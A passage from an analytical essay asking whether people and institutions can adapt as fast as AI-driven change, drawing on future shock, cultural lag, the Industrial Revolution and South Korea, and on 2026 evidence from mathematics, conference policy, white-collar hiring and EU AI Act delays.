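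The delay between start-ups and large companies matters too. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the caution of large companies, banks and hospitals, so their argument would be seriously weakened if these organisations were only months behind in using AI for their core work. Amodei measures the delay in months for a programming tool, Claude Code, and his argument would suffer if the delay for everything else turned out to be years. Claude Code spread among people who already worked on computers and could test its output by running it, and no one has yet published comparable figures for work without those advantages.

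## Whether change can outrun adaptation

Even if AI spread through banks and hospitals in months, a singularity would follow only if people and institutions could not adjust that quickly (premise 4). Hardly anyone doubts that people can adjust only so fast. People disagree about where the limit lies and what happens beyond it, partly because they mean different things by a failure to adapt.

### Overload, lag and broken careers

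Alvin Toffler was concerned with individuals. In 1965 he coined the phrase "future shock", later the title of his book *Future Shock* (1970), for what Kirkus Reviews quotes him as calling the "shattering stress and disorientation" of people who go through too much change too quickly. He regarded this as a real illness. According to a Time magazine profile excerpted in Gizmodo's *The Disease of the Future (1970)*, he believed that most people could already no longer keep up with the rate of social change, and that the neurosis and violence of the day were early signs of worse to come.

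Personal computers, mobile phones and the internet all came after *Future Shock*, and the critic Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* argues that the exact opposite of Toffler's prediction happened. Toffler's evidence also had a weakness. He relied on research by the psychiatrist Thomas Holmes, who gave points to life events and found that people with high scores were more likely to fall ill. But the death of a spouse scores 100 on Holmes's scale and moving home scores 20, and neither depends on technology. A woman who buried two children and emigrated in 1850 would have scored far higher than most readers of *Future Shock*.

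The sociologist William Ogburn was more interested in institutions. According to *William Fielding Ogburn*, a biographical article, he thought that inventions accumulate exponentially because each new one adds to the number of possible combinations. Law, family life and government adjust to them only after a delay, which he called cultural lag in his book *Social Change* (1922).

His main test case was compensation for injuries at work. By about 1870 machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers, but the courts kept applying rules from an age of small workshops, under which an injured worker had to sue and usually lost. Most states passed compensation laws only after 1910, although Germany had passed one in 1884.

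Cultural lag was a popular idea until the 1950s. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics called it subjective. Anyone can count injuries, but whether family life is "behind" the factory depends on what kind of family the observer prefers. The psychologist Floyd Allport reviewed Ogburn's book *Social Change* in a 1924 article with the same title. He found the account of lag convincing but complained that Ogburn treated culture as something separate from what people do. This complaint matters for premise 4 because employers who profited from the old injury rules had no reason to hurry, so the forty years do not measure how fast American law could change.

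Institutions that adapt after a fixed delay do not fall further behind just because technology keeps improving. If an economy keeps growing by 2 per cent a year, a forty-year-old law will date from an economy a little less than half the current size, in 2100 as well as now. At 7 per cent growth, the same law would date from an economy one-fifteenth the size. Institutions fall further behind only if growth speeds up or the delay gets longer, for instance because new problems arrive faster than a legislature can deal with them.

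The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *Social Acceleration*, compares the pace of change with the length of a life. In early modern Europe, he argues, occupations and family arrangements changed over several generations, so a son usually did his father's work. In the industrial age they changed about once a generation. More recently they have changed within a single lifetime, and people can no longer expect the occupation they trained for to last until they retire.

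The speed of change matters because societies used to adapt largely as new workers replaced retiring ones. Suppose careers last 40 years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers of every age. Retirement then removes 2.5 per cent of the original workforce a year. If the occupation has to halve in 20 years, employers can just stop hiring. If it has to halve in five, retirement removes only 12.5 per cent, and another 37.5 per cent have to find different work. American farming shrank from about 40 per cent of the workforce in 1900 to about 4 per cent in 1970, and much of that happened because farmers' children took other jobs.

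Changing occupation in mid-career is harder. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers may have to leave declining occupations, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how fast firms automate. They estimate that only about one in seven of these workers could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a certificate or other credential.

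These failures can occur separately. For example, a clerk can lose a career to software without feeling overwhelmed by change, and a court can apply an outdated rule to people who got used to the new machines long ago.

### The Industrial Revolution as a singularity

The statistician Shalizi (2010) argues in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* that the Singularity has already happened, that we call it the Industrial Revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He describes this as a "semi-crank pet notion" but supports it with a serious checklist. Technology grew exponentially, and so unpredictably that even geniuses could not extrapolate it. Human life, thought and society changed profoundly, and old constraints of space and time disappeared. Shalizi also finds the inhuman intelligences of science fiction in markets and bureaucracies, which process information on a vast scale,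 keep expanding, and treat the people who make them up as disposable.

If Shalizi is right, people can survive a singularity in von Neumann's sense. Human affairs as people knew them in 1750 did not continue, and other human affairs replaced them. But the change took about ten generations. The economist DeLong, who reprinted Shalizi's post, divides it into two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010. Even in the later stage, American incomes took some 35 years to double. Few people had to move all the way from the old way of life to the new. Even so, those who lived through the worst parts suffered greatly. Injured workers waited forty years for compensation laws, and the period Shalizi describes ends with a world war fought with industrial weapons.

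Shalizi and DeLong disagree by almost a century about when the transformation finished, which suggests that the checklist measures how much changed, not how quickly. The argument from accelerating change is about speed, so the Industrial Revolution is good evidence that people can adapt to enormous change but weak evidence that they can do it fast.

South Korea is a better test of speed. Its income per person rose roughly tenfold between 1960 and the mid-1990s, within one working life. The same growth would take more than a century at the American rate of 2 per cent a year. Koreans endured military rule for much of this period, but their society did not break down. This suggests that people can cope with much faster change than Toffler thought bearable. However, Koreans were mostly adopting technologies that other countries already knew how to use and regulate, and a society that invents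 new technologies has no such examples to follow.

### Who chooses

When the people affected by a new tool also decide whether to adopt it, those who can't keep up will generally carry on without it. But often someone else decides, so this is less reassuring than people who raise the diffusion objection think.

| How a technology reaches people | Example | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
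| They choose it | A family and a microwave oven | They cook as before |
| Their competitors use it | A farmer and hybrid corn | They earn less than before |
| Others use it on them or around them | A job applicant and screening software | They usually can't refuse |

Competition can force farmers to adopt a new technology at the pace of the quickest adopters, even before they trust it. Suppose corn costs $5 a bushel to grow and sells for $5.50. A new seed cuts the cost to $4. The first farmers to plant it make $1.50 a bushel, but as others follow, the harvest grows and the price falls to $4.50. A farmer who kept the old seed because he didn't yet trust it now loses 50 cents on every bushel. He was free to refuse the seed, but he could not keep his earlier income, and now he has to adopt it or leave farming.

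Vinge used competition of this kind to argue that the singularity was inevitable. Fisher and Severini note that the appeal to competitive advantage was new in his 1993 paper, and they think theorists should treat a "competition explosion" as a separate mechanism from the intelligence explosion. They add that people who expect AI to transform society feel extra pressure to get it first.

Competition takes time to work. A bank whose rivals have cut their costs by 5 per cent can survive for years on its existing customers. Competitive pressure therefore speeds the spread of new technology much more in corn farming or software than in banking.

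A technology can also harm people when hardly anyone uses it. In a field of 100 researchers who each write one paper a year, the number of papers doubles if one of them uses AI to write a hundred more. Only 1 per cent of the researchers have adopted AI, but reviewers have twice as much to read. Adoption figures are therefore a poor guide to how many people a technology affects. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because a handful of governments own them and everybody is exposed to the risk.

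People who never adopted a technology can sometimes get a public authority to protect them, as happened with Waymo's cars in California. But the state could see the cars and knew who owned them. Authorities would find it much harder to stop anonymous people from using software that runs in another country.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine that the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925 to 2025 had all happened in the ten years after 1925. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested a bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and astronauts would have walked on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis would have been over in 31 hours, with President Kennedy taking 20 minutes to decide how to answer the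 Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

If everything sped up equally, including human thought, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version of the thought experiment, in which the century keeps its full length and people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Technology arrives on its usual schedule, but people have a tenth of the usual time to understand it, argue about it and decide what to do.

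The waking-hours version clearly illustrates premise 4, but the compressed century also assumes premise 3. Much of what changed between 1925 and 2025 was diffusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list includes national electricity grids and the spread of tractors, and faster research would not have sped these up tenfold. They accept that AI would speed up some fields of research more than others, but this concerns invention rather than diffusion.

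The best examples from proponents of the singularity argument are technologies that can have large effects without spreading widely. The United States dropped the first atomic bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and one government's decision to use it was enough to change world politics. Proponents also worry about new biological weapons, drone swarms, and small groups that use AI to seize power, none of which would need many users.

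One reply is that AI would speed up adaptation too. Kurzweil expects people to keep up by merging with their machines, but advice from AI might be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems could check claims, forecast the effects of policies and broker agreements between rivals. An AI negotiator could read both sides' secrets, reach a deal and then delete everything except the agreement. They also cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

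They still think people can't leave every problem for better AI to solve. AI that disrupts public debate may arrive before AI that can help govern it. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and leaders who have not studied a problem beforehand may be unable to learn enough in time. Government purchasing and privacy rules could keep officials from using the best systems, and some officials might refuse advice they expect to dislike.

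The last of these problems is the hardest for the hopeful reply to answer. AI could draft an excellent law within an hour, but legislators would still have to agree on whose interests it should serve. American states could have copied Germany's workers' compensation law in 1890, so they were not held back by the lack of a draft.

### Mathematics in 2026

AI has sped up discovery in mathematics more clearly than in other fields, so mathematicians were among the first who had to adapt. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points. In early October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems.

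Between those events, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Nine per cent said they had become more likely to stay, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, and 76 per cent expected AI to make it harder to get a job that could lead to a permanent post.

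Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. They distributed it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and worried people may have been keener to answer. It would also count a fall from 90 to 85 per cent the same as a decision to leave. Young scientists change their plans for other reasons too. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) describes a survey from March 2025, when the American government was tightening its policies on research funding and foreign students. A third of the young biomedical researchers who had been planning an academic career no longer expected to have one. But almost all the mathematicians answered before OpenAI's October release, so their outlook may have worsened since.

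Established mathematicians seem less troubled. For *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an Understanding AI reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the field's main congress in July and found many optimistic about their own work. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool" for someone at a later stage of a career, and says the real question is how to protect what could be lost for good. A professor with a secure job can try out new methods, but a student who began a doctorate in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, might finish in 2027 in a profession that rewards different skills. That would be the kind of change Rosa describes, within five years.

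Refusing to use AI did not protect people from its effects. One respondent's lab had agreed to work on a problem with very little AI. A visiting student heard a presentation on the problem and then sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof. Other respondents worried that hiring committees would expect dozens of papers, or that jobs would go to those who could afford the most powerful models.

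One institution in a neighbouring field adapted within months. STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its committee says that it expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The 99-member committee voted to limit each author to five papers and publish every submission under its authors' names. It also required a video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

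In November the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, more than the committee had expected even though it had limited submissions. If each paper needs three reviews, each committee member is responsible for about 50, up from 24, before passing any on to outside reviewers. The committee has allowed reviewers to use AI but still expects them to judge the work themselves. AI is therefore speeding up part of the adaptation, as we would expect if the hopeful reply is right.

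STOC could act this fast because one committee sets the rules for one event and can change them again next year. Its members call the new policies experiments. It is too early to know how well the rules work because, according to STOC's *Call for Papers*, authors will hear in February 2027 whether their papers were accepted. The limit of five papers also helps by slowing authors down, which would be hard to do across a whole economy.

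### Hiring and the law

Office work may be adapting mainly through reduced hiring. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

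A fall of 700,000 jobs is about 2 per cent in three and a half years. If workers had 40-year careers and evenly spread ages, nearly 9 per cent would retire in that time, so firms can shrink at this pace without dismissing anyone. People who already have office jobs get time to adapt, and most of the harm falls on newcomers. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

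AI may not be the main cause. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and to firms reversing their heavy pandemic hiring. The timing supports these explanations, because the decline began only five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most employees were not yet using AI at work. The figure of 1.5 million also assumes that a pre-pandemic trend would have continued. North Dallas Gazette's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) describes a University of Maryland study of 155 million job advertisements, which found no sign that AI was reducing overall demand for workers and found demand for new graduates rising in 2025. Total demand can hold up while office jobs disappear, but the two studies' findings on entry-level jobs are harder to reconcile. The best evidence that AI plays some part is the small gap between industries that use AI widely and the rest.

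European Union lawmakers have had more trouble keeping to their own schedule. The EU's AI Act puts special duties on high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and these duties were due to begin in August 2026. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

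For hiring and credit software, the time from proposal to enforcement has therefore grown from a little over five years to more than six and a half. The technology has sped up over the same period, so institutions are falling further behind. At the rate Roodman and Bye measured, the price of a given level of AI performance falls about thirtyfold in sixteen months, the length of this delay.

The delay does not prove that the law could not have kept up. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and enforcing duties that nobody knows how to meet might have been worse than waiting. Companies had also lobbied for more time, so some of the lag reflects their interests, as it did with compensation for injured workers. Europe was still much quicker than the American states had been, since it wrote its rules before most of the software was in wide use. But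 firms can buy screening software whenever they are ready, while the applicants it rejects must wait at least sixteen months longer for the law's protection.
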